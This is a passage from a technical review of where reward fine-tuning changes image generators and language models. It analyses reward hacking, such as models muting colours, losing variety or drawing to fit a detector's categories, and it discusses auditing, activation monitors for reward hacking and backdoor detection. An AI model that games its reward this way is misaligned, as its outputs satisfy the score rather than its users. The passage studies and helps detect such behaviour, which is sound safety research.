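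This is good evidence that developers can reduce one kind of damage with little loss of reward. It is less clear how much people would notice, because both judges are AI models that were instructed to look for excessive sharpening and clipped highlights, the faults the penalty is meant to reduce. The training method also affected realism more than the penalty did. On SD3.5-M with PickScore, the DPO model scored 0.468 without the penalty, while the NFT model scored 0.310 with it, although the DPO model reached a lower reward.

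### How the reward responds to length

Pan and colleagues also tested whether longer velocities raise the reward directly. For each picture and step, they calculated

S(t) = v(xₜ, t)·a(t)

where a(t) is the gradient of the final reward with respect to the latent at that step. A large S(t) means that a small stretch of the velocity would change the reward a lot, and its sign shows whether the reward would rise or fall. Over 6,400 samples from SD3.5-M, S(t) was often large for individual pictures, but positive and negative values nearly cancelled. The spread between pictures was 3 to 100 times the size of the average.

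The researchers infer that limiting the length is unlikely to remove reward systematically. This inference holds best at the steps where the ratio is near 100. With 6,400 samples, the standard error of the average is 1/80 of the spread, so an average one third as large as the spread is clearly not zero, though it is small compared with the differences between pictures. The calculation also covers only very small stretches.

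In the HPSv2 experiments, shortening the NFT model's velocities after training removed about two fifths of its gain, while applying the penalty during training kept all of it. Evidently, a model that cannot gain reward by lengthening its velocity can learn other changes that work equally well.

Pan and colleagues leave out Flow-GRPO because its training gradient passes through the ratio of step probabilities. In NFT, AWM and DPO, the gradient instead acts on the squared distance between the predicted velocity and a target at a single step. Most of the evidence about where fine-tuning changes the generator comes from Flow-GRPO models, whose velocities may not grow in the same way.

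### Side effects in the same vectors

Steering vectors closely reproduce Flow-GRPO's side effects. Meral and colleagues measured colour energy, the summed variance of a picture's two colour channels, in the two SD3.5-M models tuned on PickScore. They also measured diversity within each prompt, using a vision network to compare pictures made from different starting noises. All values except the reward gain are ratios to the base model.

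| | Tuned with KL penalty | Its steering vectors | Tuned without KL penalty | Its steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore gain | 1.560 | 1.416 | 1.693 | 1.612 |
| Colour energy | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.379 | 0.377 |
| Within-prompt diversity | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.456 | 0.457 |

The tuned model with the KL penalty has a little over half the base model's colour energy, and its pictures for one prompt are about half as varied. The vectors reproduce both losses almost exactly. They also reproduce a smaller loss of variety when the prompt is empty, where the ratio to the base model's variety is 0.850 for the tuned model and 0.847 for the vectors.

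The muted colours contrast with the over-saturated pictures from Janus-Pro trained on HPS. An auditor who looked only for over-saturation would miss the change in these models.

The colour change by itself accounts for little of the reward gain. Meral and colleagues fitted one colour and tone adjustment that made the base model's pictures match the tuned model's palette, then applied it to pictures for other prompts, which recovered 8% of the PickScore gain. But they adjusted every picture the same way, so colour changes that suit a particular scene could matter more. Restoring the original palette to the tuned model's pictures would show more directly how much the reward depends on the muted colours.

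The gain and the damage may still be separable, even though the vectors produce both. The fitting procedure matched the tuned model's velocity, with no term for reward, colour or variety, so it did not select for one effect over another. Someone could fit vectors with an added penalty for lost colour or variety and see how much of the gain remains. The experiment does show that one constant shift can produce both the gain and the damage, so finding a shift that reproduces a reward gain is not evidence that the gain is free of hacking.

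Whether these side effects count as hacking is also debatable. In the user study described earlier, raters preferred the aesthetics of pictures made with the fitted PickScore vectors over the base model's 67% of the time, despite the muted colours. But they compared single pictures, so they would not have seen the loss of variety between samples.

Some of that loss may come from the model making fewer mistakes. Zhang and Liu found that diversity within a prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24 in the GenEval-tuned model, and from 0.39 to 0.22 on spatial-relation prompts. Wrong pictures vary in many ways, so a model that makes fewer of them will usually produce less varied pictures. But the pictures for spatial-relation prompts also converged on a single stereotyped layout, which wasn't necessary to make them correct.

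### What the KL penalty holds back

In the two PickScore models, the penalty seems to reduce side effects more than it reduces reward gain. The model trained with the penalty gained 8% less reward than the one trained without it. Its colour energy fell by 45% instead of 62%, and its diversity by 48% instead of 54%. The models are separate public checkpoints and may differ in more than the penalty.

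Zhang and Liu examined a different checkpoint, trained on GenEval without the penalty. Every picture it produces has the same pale background, and different starting noises lead to nearly identical compositions. These problems don't show up in its average success rate, which was 0.92, against 0.91 for the model trained with the penalty.

Training can closely match a model's pictures to what the detector accepts. The model trained with the KL penalty still draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector rejects. Without the penalty, the model draws an animal, and every picture passes. It also draws "a brown orange" as a dried slice, which passes 97% of the time.

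Both pictures are acceptable answers to their prompts, and a person might prefer the animal to the toy. But training without the KL penalty also made the model worse on other prompts. Success rates fell more than 10 percentage points below the base model's on ten prompts, compared with one prompt when the penalty was used. For "a white sandwich", the success rate was 28% in the base model, 84% after training with the penalty and 3% after training without it. Zhang and Liu conclude that removing the penalty lets the model adopt the detector's categories and also drift in ways that the reward does not measure.

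### Side effects at different steps

Some evidence suggests that loss of variety can be separated from the gain by denoising step. In *ImageReFL* (2025), Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on HPSv2.1 or PickScore with the backpropagation method ReFL. As training on HPSv2.1 continued, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated increasingly similar faces and added spots of light to its backgrounds.

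The researchers then used the base model for the first 10 of 40 steps and the tuned model for the other 30. The pictures became noticeably more varied with no visible loss of quality. Switching later increased variety further but reduced quality. Much of the loss of variety therefore arises in the first quarter of sampling, and ReFL's gain in appearance seems to depend little on using the tuned weights there. The first quarter mattered far more for the prompt-matching reward that Anil and colleagues used, so this way of separating the gain from the loss of variety may not work for every reward.

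ReFL produced high-quality pictures only when the tuned weights were used for about 30 denoising steps, even though its gradient passes through just one step. This supports the earlier explanation that training on a late step also changes the model's behaviour at earlier steps.

Sorokin and colleagues also changed where in denoising the gain arises. In their method, ImageReFL, the model starts from a partly noised real image, finishes denoising it and is trained on the reward for the result. Ordinary diffusion training and occasional ReFL updates keep the model stable. When the base model handled the first 30 steps and the fine-tuned model only the last 10, the images matched or exceeded ReFL's in quality and were more varied.

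The late steps may carry different side effects. In SGPO, Yan and colleagues assume that further reward training exaggerates details once the layout is fixed. Their late-stage objective therefore pulls each estimate of the finished picture towards the base model's output:

r = −½·‖x(estimate) − x(base)‖²

Methods that reach the same reward can differ in how much they worsen other scores. In one comparison, researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6.0, up from 5.51, then checked scores that had not been training targets. DDPO lowered PickScore from 21.29 to 20.99 and a measure of variety from 0.646 to 0.601, while SGPO raised them to 21.56 and 0.653.

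SGPO changes the objective at all three stages, so that comparison doesn't show that the late steps caused the damage. In a separate test with PickScore as the reward, removing only the late-stage objective slightly lowered the CLIP score for prompt matching, from 0.244 to 0.241, and the aesthetic score, from 5.81 to 5.77.

### What a test of detection by location would need

A detector based on location would compare a tuned model with its base, measure which steps, layers or pathways changed, and classify the model as hacked or clean. Testing it requires models whose status is known. Researchers could plant a known flaw in a reward, train some models with the flawed version and others with a corrected one, and have people check the pictures. The two groups should use the same base models and training methods and reach similar reward gains. Otherwise the detector could tell them apart by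 training method or the size of the change rather than by hacking.

The detector would then have to classify models that its designers had not used to build it, including some with new rewards and training methods, because ImageReFL shows that a different training recipe can move the gain to other denoising steps. The results should count both false alarms and missed cases per model, since thousands of pictures from one model still provide only one test of the detector. If it raised no false alarms on ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

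An image-only baseline is just as important. Anyone with samples from both models can measure colour energy and variety, or run ArtifactReward, without access to weights or activations. Knowing which denoising steps, layers or attention pathways are involved would help detect hacking only if it revealed cases that these simpler checks miss, or took less effort.

None of these studies of image generators has run such a test. Pan and colleagues' models, trained with and without NormGuard, come closest to the matched groups the test needs, because they reach similar rewards but differ in picture quality. But NormGuard's penalty acts directly on velocity length, so a detector that used length would almost automatically separate the two groups.

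Research on language models offers a partial example. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions or on examples of reward hacking. They trained a monitor to tell the two kinds of model apart by their activations, then tested it on unseen models trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples.

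The researchers compared the monitor's label for each answer with GPT-4o's. On the mixed models, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. Even a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89 if 80% of them were hacks. The test also cannot show that activations reveal more than the answers do, because it treated GPT-4o's labels, which were based on the answers, as correct. An image study that used ArtifactReward to label its models would have the same problem.

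## What an auditor of an image model can learn from location

An auditor may have much less to work with than that test requires. A company might release a tuned generator alongside its base without saying what reward it used, so a reviewer would have two checkpoints and nothing else. The methods in the earlier sections suggest an audit in five steps:

1. Generate pictures with both models from the same prompts and starting noise, and list the visible differences.
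2. Run both models on the same noisy latents and compare their velocities at each step.
3. Fit steering vectors to the tuned model, first in both token streams and then in each stream alone.
4. Add the vectors to the base model on neutral prompts and on the empty prompt.
5. Use tools that describe activations to put the change into words.

This is a proposal. Each step builds on published work, but nobody seems to have carried out the whole sequence on a model whose reward they did not know.

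### Starting with the pictures

The first step needs few resources and no access to activations. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) automates it with a method called CompCon. A vision-language model compares two generators' images for the same prompt and lists features that appear more often in one set. CLIP scores then show which of these differences hold across many prompts. A language model proposes what kind of prompt triggers a difference and writes new prompts of that kind. Both generators produce images from the new prompts, and the language model uses the results to revise the proposal.

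Dunlap and colleagues tested CompCon on 60 planted differences, such as neon colours that appear only in peaceful scenes. Its best guess at the visual feature scored 0.60 on average, and its best guess at the triggering prompts scored 0.64, where 1 is a match and 0.5 is a related answer. The language-model calls cost about $0.50 per comparison, plus $0.02 for each round of refining a guess. Each planted difference affected 50 of 250 prompts, so the test gives little evidence of how well CompCon finds rare behaviour. The main comparisons of real models also used separately developed generators, which probably differ more than a base model and its tuned version.

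The auditor could also score both sets of pictures with public reward models and look for the largest gain. This might identify the type of reward but not the exact one. For example, training SD3.5-M on PickScore also raised its HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores and its OCR accuracy.

Comparing velocities mainly shows an auditor which steps and prompts to examine more closely, though an unusually long velocity could be a sign of the excessive contrast that Pan and colleagues found.

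### Location without a reward score

Most results in the earlier sections are shares of the reward gain, which an auditor can't calculate without access to the reward. The velocity match is a poor substitute because vectors can reproduce nearly all of the gain without matching the velocity closely.

An auditor can measure how much of a visible change in the pictures the steering vectors reproduce. Pictures from the PickScore-tuned SD3.5-M have 0.550 times the colour energy of the base model's, and adding steering vectors to the base model gives 0.542 times. The vectors therefore reproduce (1 − 0.542) ÷ (1 − 0.550), or 102%, of the colour loss. Repeating the calculation with vectors restricted to the early steps or the text stream would show where the colour loss arises, but Meral and colleagues report colour and variety only for full sets of vectors. If a restricted set raised preference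 scores without muting the colours, that would be direct evidence that the two effects can be separated.

### What the fitting costs

Anyone who can rent a single large GPU can afford the fitting. The times below include generating the tuned model's images and measuring the average activation differences.

| Tuned model | Distinct prompts | Updates | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore (with or without KL penalty) | 10,000 | 4,500 | 8.9 |
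| SD3.5-M, OCR accuracy or GenEval | 10,000 | 3,000 | 6.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 2,048 | 1,500 | 5.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | 1,024 | 1,500 | 16.8 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 512 | 1,500 | 69.7 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | 512 | 1,500 | 22.4 |

On SD3.5-M, an auditor could cover every restriction discussed so far with three fits, one for both streams together, one for the text stream and one for the image stream. The fitting loss separates by guidance pass and step bin, so the auditor can take the vectors for the conditional pass or the early steps from a finished set without refitting. Three PickScore fits would take at most 27 GPU-hours, and less if they reused the same pictures.

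The choice of prompts may be a bigger problem than the amount of computation. For the OCR model, 64 distinct prompts were enough, with about 156 pictures per prompt (roughly 10,000 in total), but all 64 asked for written text. An auditor who didn't suspect a text-rendering reward might use general prompts, few of which ask for lettering, and nobody has tested whether the vectors would then reproduce the OCR gain. The exact prompts may matter less for preference rewards. Meral and colleagues fitted the vectors for DanceGRPO's HPSv2.1 model on the prompts that Flow-GRPO uses for PickScore, and recovered nearly all of the gain.

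### Neutral and empty prompts

Adding the vectors to a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a room" could reveal features that the tuned model adds to every picture. For instance, Zhang and Liu's GenEval model without a KL penalty put a pale background behind everything.

Given an empty prompt and the same noise, the PickScore vectors and the tuned model produce nearly the same pictures. Both lose about 15% of their variety with the empty prompt and about 48% with ordinary prompts, so an auditor who used only the empty prompt would greatly underestimate the loss. Guidance may explain part of the difference. It has no effect with an empty prompt, because the tuned model's conditional and unconditional passes are identical, but with an ordinary prompt it amplifies any change in how the model responds to the words.

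The effects of tuning on rewards that depend on the prompt should be harder to detect with empty or neutral prompts. An empty prompt contains no words for a model tuned on OCR accuracy to spell, and no objects for one tuned on GenEval to arrange. An auditor who finds no change on neutral prompts therefore can't conclude that the tuning was harmless.

### Can the vectors identify the reward?

An auditor might be able to identify an unknown reward by fitting vectors to models with known rewards, inserting the resulting keys and values into the unknown model, and seeing which set changes its velocity least. In the restored-gain test described earlier, the OCR vectors preserved far more of the OCR model's gain than the PickScore vectors did. But that published test compared only two rewards, on one tuned model, and scored the pictures with the OCR reward itself.

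Comparing the vectors' values directly would be simpler but less reliable. Two fits to the same OCR model had nearly equal gains but a cosine similarity of only 0.33, so different sets of vectors can imitate the same model.

Much of this mismatch arises because one fit started at zero, while the other started at the average activation differences and barely moved away from them. When Meral and colleagues compared the first fit with only what training had added to the second, the similarity was 0.90. The average differences do little for OCR accuracy, but they make up most of the second fit's length and hide the part that the two fits share.

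An auditor should therefore start every fit from zero before comparing vectors. Even then, the auditor could conclude little from a similarity of 0.90 without knowing how similar the vectors for different rewards are, which the paper does not report. If the similarity between OCR and GenEval vectors were 0.85, the measure could hardly distinguish the two rewards. The auditor would also need several training runs on the same reward to see how much the vectors vary between runs.

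### What the vectors leave out

The fitted vectors leave unexplained about 12% of the squared velocity gap to the PickScore model and 31% of the gap to the OCR model. Some of this remainder could be behaviour that appears only on unusual prompts.

A large remainder isn't suspicious in itself. More than half of the gap remained in the randomized copy of the PickScore model that Meral and colleagues used as a control, where nobody had hidden anything. Much of the remainder may consist of small differences between individual pictures. On 1,017 combinations of OCR prompt and starting noise, neither the base nor the tuned model wrote the text correctly, but the steered model did in 27% of cases.

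A small remainder doesn't rule out a hidden behaviour either, because the measure is an average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand triggers a hidden behaviour, and the squared gap on that prompt is ten times the usual size. The behaviour then makes up only about 1% of the average gap, so vectors that explained 99% of the gap could miss it. The auditor might also never see the behaviour, since 500 random prompts would have only a 39% chance of including a trigger. If the trigger were an invented word, that chance would be close to zero.

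Ranking prompts by how much of the gap remains after a constant shift would be more useful than averaging across them. Any prompts that match exceptionally poorly would deserve a closer look, because their behaviour may depend on something the shift can't reproduce. The ranking could only help find triggers that were in the auditor's prompts.

The nearest test used four public DreamBooth models with known trigger words. When the prompt included the trigger word, the vectors reproduced much of the subject's appearance. Without the trigger word, they did not increase the resemblance detectably more than the DreamBooth model itself did. A constant shift can therefore reproduce part of a triggered behaviour while leaving it dependent on the trigger. However, the researchers knew the trigger words in advance, unlike an auditor looking for hidden behaviour.

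### Tools that could name the change

A steering vector doesn't provide a verbal description of what changed. Several tools can describe activations in image models, but the studies below applied them to one released generator at a time and didn't compare a base model with its reward-tuned version.

Sparse autoencoders are the most established method. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers name each feature by looking at the pictures in which it is most active. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applied them to SDXL Turbo. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi could predict a picture's composition from the active features before the first denoising step had finished. Their interventions changed composition in the early steps, style in the middle steps and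 only minor textures in the final steps.

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on FLUX.1-schnell and had a vision-language model write the feature descriptions. Adding a feature to the activations often worked only when the prompt was already related to it, which is a problem for an audit. For example, an anime feature affected images generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person".

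The other problem is that a few directions contain most of the variation in FLUX.1-schnell's activations. Without a correction for this, more than 99% of the autoencoder's features never became active, and the rest described only those few directions. In SD3.5-M, the directions of greatest variation contribute almost nothing to the OCR gain. If the same is true of tuned FLUX models, an autoencoder trained without the correction would mostly describe parts of the activations that matter little to the reward. Shabalin and colleagues corrected the imbalance by rescaling the activations, but they trained mostly on pure-noise inputs and only on the image stream.

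Researchers have also designed dictionaries for comparing two models, so far mainly language models. A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models' activations and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature with no direction in the base model appears to be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that the training penalty can erase the base direction of a feature that the base model does use, which makes the feature look new when it isn't. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders also miss subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning.

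*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with an autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations:

Δa ≈ W·f + b

Here f lists the active features, W contains their directions and b is the same for every input. If tuning had added the same vector everywhere, b could represent the whole change and no feature would need to be active. For a reward-tuned image model, the features would therefore describe whatever varies between prompts, including any triggered behaviour. But b would probably be close to the average activation difference, which reproduces the reward gain poorly. Shabalin and colleagues suggest using crosscoders to compare FLUX.1-schnell with FLUX.1-dev, but leave this to future work.

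### Asking questions about activations

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about SD3.5-M's activations, such as what colour an object will be in the finished picture. The training data contained 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 pictures. At steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, the language model's answers were more accurate than those of a larger vision-language model that saw the partly denoised picture. The language model could identify object placement and lighting early, while its accuracy on colours and clothing improved more at later steps.

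An auditor can use the decoder to find which components affect an attribute. This is more useful than predicting the finished pictures, which the auditor already has. Yamamoto and colleagues used gradients to score 1,375 attention and feed-forward components by their influence on the decoder's answer. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from a second run whose prompt specified a different attribute.

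| How the components were chosen | Attribute changed, 4 components | Attribute changed, 32 components |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Gradients through a vision-language model | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Gradients through the decoder | 56.2% | 86.3% |

An auditor could use the same procedure to test whether the components that determine a feature such as a plain background differ between a tuned model and its base model. The decoder was trained only on the base model's activations, so the auditor would first have to check its answers against the tuned model's finished pictures. Each decoder covers one denoising step and takes about nine days to train on one A100, far longer than fitting the vectors. The study also used only one generator, and a language model judged the results.

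Researchers use circuit tracing to find how earlier features combine to produce a later one. Mazur and colleagues used it to explain why FLUX.1-schnell draws "a white stop sign" in red. Features on the words "stop sign" activated a red feature in the image stream more strongly than the features for "white" suppressed it. An auditor could check whether reward tuning had weakened the association between stop signs and red.

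Computing one graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100, and each graph covers only one feature at one layer, position and denoising step. For image-stream features, the named sources account for 46% of the target's input, and approximation errors for another 30%. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain why attention changed. This is a serious limitation for reward-tuned SD3.5-M, where most of the gain depends on changes to the text keys and values that image tokens attend to.

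### Finding a change and choosing where to edit

An auditor who finds an unwanted change may want to remove it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that in language models, the place where a method finds information may not be the best place to change it.

One study used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. In one example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the correct answer is "Seattle". Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" makes the correct answer very unlikely. The researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers that best recover the answer carry the fact.

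Next, they edited one layer's weights to replace the fact with a false one, and compared the edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the explanation may be that average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was also a weak guide for other editing methods and for erasing or strengthening a fact, where it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information, which is not necessarily where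 an edit works best.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit is evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. The GPT-J results suggest that it is weak evidence, because edits succeeded in many layers. The same caution applies to steering vectors fitted to one stream, which can produce most of the gain even if the tuned model produces it elsewhere.

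Location has been somewhat more useful in image models. Staniszewski and colleagues got better lettering by fine-tuning only SDXL's three text layers than by fine-tuning all its cross-attention layers. Swapping the components that Yamamoto and colleagues identified also worked far better than swapping random ones, but their gradient scores estimate the effect of exactly that kind of swap. Similarly, tracing helped Hase and colleagues most when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing test. Location seems most useful when the edit closely resembles the test used to find it.

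Knowing the location may also help an edit do less damage. Mazur and colleagues suppressed four features to correct colours that FLUX.1-schnell usually gets wrong. When they chose three of the four from a circuit graph, 82.1% of pictures had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% when they chose features that were often active together with the target, a difference that was not statistically significant. The edit destroyed the object in 13.8% of pictures with the graph-based choice and 21.7% with the other.

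If an auditor wants to restore colours that fine-tuning has muted, a result showing where the tuning changed the model is a reason to try an edit there first. The auditor would still need to try the same edit in other places and measure how much colour each one restores and how much it reduces prompt accuracy.

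## Where reward fine-tuning acts in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers reward-tune it much as they do an image generator, by scoring several answers to each question and making the better ones more probable. In mathematics, the score is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Constant vectors reproduce about as much of the gain in language models as in image generators, although a good part of that gain comes from presenting answers properly and choosing words less randomly.

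### Which weights change

Most weights barely changed in the reward-tuned language models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. Nearly every layer and weight matrix has a similar proportion of weights that did change, except the normalization layers, which hardly changed at all. In four models, the update matrices averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, whereas a LoRA restricts updates to a low rank.

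Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. The difference seems to depend more on whether the model learns from its own text than on whether training uses a reward. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a filtered set of its own answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

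When two preference-training runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that one run changed also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found no shared update direction between different reward-tuned models. These findings can both be true, because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions. But *Sparsity Curse* also found most of the changed weights in the intermediate layers, which conflicts with the even spread across layers that Mukherjee and colleagues report.

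Rounding complicates all these counts. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* cites a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accepts that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argues that it reveals a real tendency to change some weights more than others. In its tests, reward training changed "principal weights" less often than chance would predict. These are roughly the entries that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions.

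Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that retraining only the changed weights produces nearly the same model as full training. In one run, 90.5% of the final weights matched, but 77% to 80% of the weights were frozen and matched automatically. Only half to three fifths of the retrained weights matched. The partly frozen model's test scores are better evidence that the other weights can stay frozen.

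### How few numbers training needs

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the trainable part much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a frozen matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ·(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)·Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions of W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v. Several matrices can share these numbers, so a very small set can alter every layer.

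The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after policy-gradient training.

| Numbers trained | Average accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The first and last scores come from an earlier paper's evaluation, so the shares are approximate. The starting score matters even more for the headline result, an accuracy of about 91% with 13 numbers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but the results table gives 88.2%, so the gain is either about 15 points or less than 4.

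Supervised training did worse with so few parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 and 84% with 120, against 91% and 95% for reward training. Morris and colleagues attribute this to how much information each method trains the model to store. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so four answers to each of 7,500 problems, over three passes, provide at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A written solution contains far more information, much of it irrelevant to getting the answer right, and supervised training fits the model to all of it.

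The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the supervised model learned from solutions it had not written. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar text alone requires larger changes. The number of trained parameters needed also varied by model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems.

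TinyLoRA changes each matrix along its strongest directions, while *The Path Not Taken* finds that unrestricted training tends to avoid the weights that matter most to those directions. If both are right, training can succeed in places it would not normally use. Similarly, newly fitted vectors in the image stream of SD3.5-M could produce a gain that the full set of vectors produced elsewhere.

### Constant vectors trained on mathematics

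Sinii and colleagues froze every weight and used policy gradients to train one vector per layer, which the model adds at every token. The table shows four models that they trained and tested on GSM8K.

| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Vectors only | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 88% |
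| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |

These shares are close to the 90% to 96% that fitted vectors recover in image models. On the harder MATH problems, the shares ranged from 80% to 116%. A rank-4 LoRA recovered at least half of the shortfall on GSM8K for the first three models, but it had more parameters and its effect also depended on the input, so either difference could explain the improvement.

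The 0.6% score understates Qwen2.5-1.5B's ability at arithmetic, because the reward counted an answer only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), where the language model Claude graded the answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% on GSM8K before reward fine-tuning. The prompts and sampling differed, but the comparison suggests that up to two thirds of the 78-point gain came from learning to put answers in the required format.

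In a second study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained a vector at one layer at a time. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. All scores except those in the second row come from sampling at temperature 1, where the model draws each token according to its predicted probabilities.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
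| Base model | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Base model, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector, at layer 16 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights trained | 43.8% | 26.4% |

A single vector in a middle layer recovers nearly nine tenths of the gain in both models. Most other layers of the Qwen model work almost as well, scoring between 35% and 40%, but layers 23 and 24 reach only 21%. An equivalent test on SD3.5-M would train a vector at one block alone. The published block results for SD3.5-M come from deleting parts of a finished set, which tends to understate what each part could do on its own.

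The second row shows how much of the gain might come from reducing randomness. Always choosing the most probable token, without any training, gives an improvement equal to 36% of Qwen's gain and 67% of Llama's. Sinii and colleagues think a single-layer vector falls short of the full set partly because it can't reduce the randomness of the model's predictions enough.

The vectors differ from layer to layer. When a shift added early in the Qwen model reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there. By the final layer, though, the shifts from all earlier layers pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The vector trained at the final layer had a similarity of only about 0.21 with them.

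The gain in language models does not always depend on attention. The vector in the Qwen model's second-to-last layer kept more than half of its effect when the researchers added it after the final block's attention operation. Adding it to the values of one attention head recovered the rest, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys did little. SD3.5-M's gain, by contrast, depends heavily on image tokens attending to changed text. However, the language-model test covers a position with only one block left, which gives a shift little opportunity to act through attention.

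Vectors trained on one model often improve a closely related one. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

### Steering only where the models disagree

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether reward training teaches new ways of reasoning or better judgement about when to use familiar ones. They combined a base model with its tuned version in a hybrid that writes each token as follows:

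1. Both models predict the next token from the text so far.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, a small sparse autoencoder sorts the tuned model's activations into one of 5 to 15 reasoning behaviours, such as checking a result.
4. The hybrid adds the vector for that behaviour to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

The researchers trained each vector to make the base model predict the tuned model's next token where the two models disagreed. They compared three tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, all of which reached at least 95% on both benchmarks. The shares below show how much of each model's improvement the hybrid recovered.

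| Tuned model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward training | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of a stronger model's reasoning | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reward training | 29% | 14% |

Across model sizes and three benchmarks, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gain from reward training and 11% of the gain from imitation. For the reward-trained models, it steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, while imitation adds new kinds of reasoning. This resembles the contrast between reward-tuned image models and DreamBooth, where constant vectors missed details of unfamiliar subjects.

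Controls on two of the reward-trained models support part of the conclusion. The full method recovered about 77% of their gain on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing a behaviour at random cut that to 20–28%, and random vectors of the same length lowered scores below the base model's. But the tuned model runs throughout and decides where and how to steer, so the hybrid's score doesn't show what the base model could do alone. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the poor results for imitation could mean the fitting procedure failed to find suitable vectors.

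Sinii and colleagues added constant vectors at every token and still came close to full training, which makes a separate timing rule look less necessary. The frozen network may already respond to a constant shift at the right moments, much as an image generator turns one shift into different corrections for different prompts. Both studies used Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the constant vectors produced 94% of the gain on GSM8K and the hybrid recovered 71%. These shares aren't directly comparable because the studies differed in their prompts, grading and reward training, and answer format may account for much of the gain in the constant-vector study.

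### The features that training strengthens

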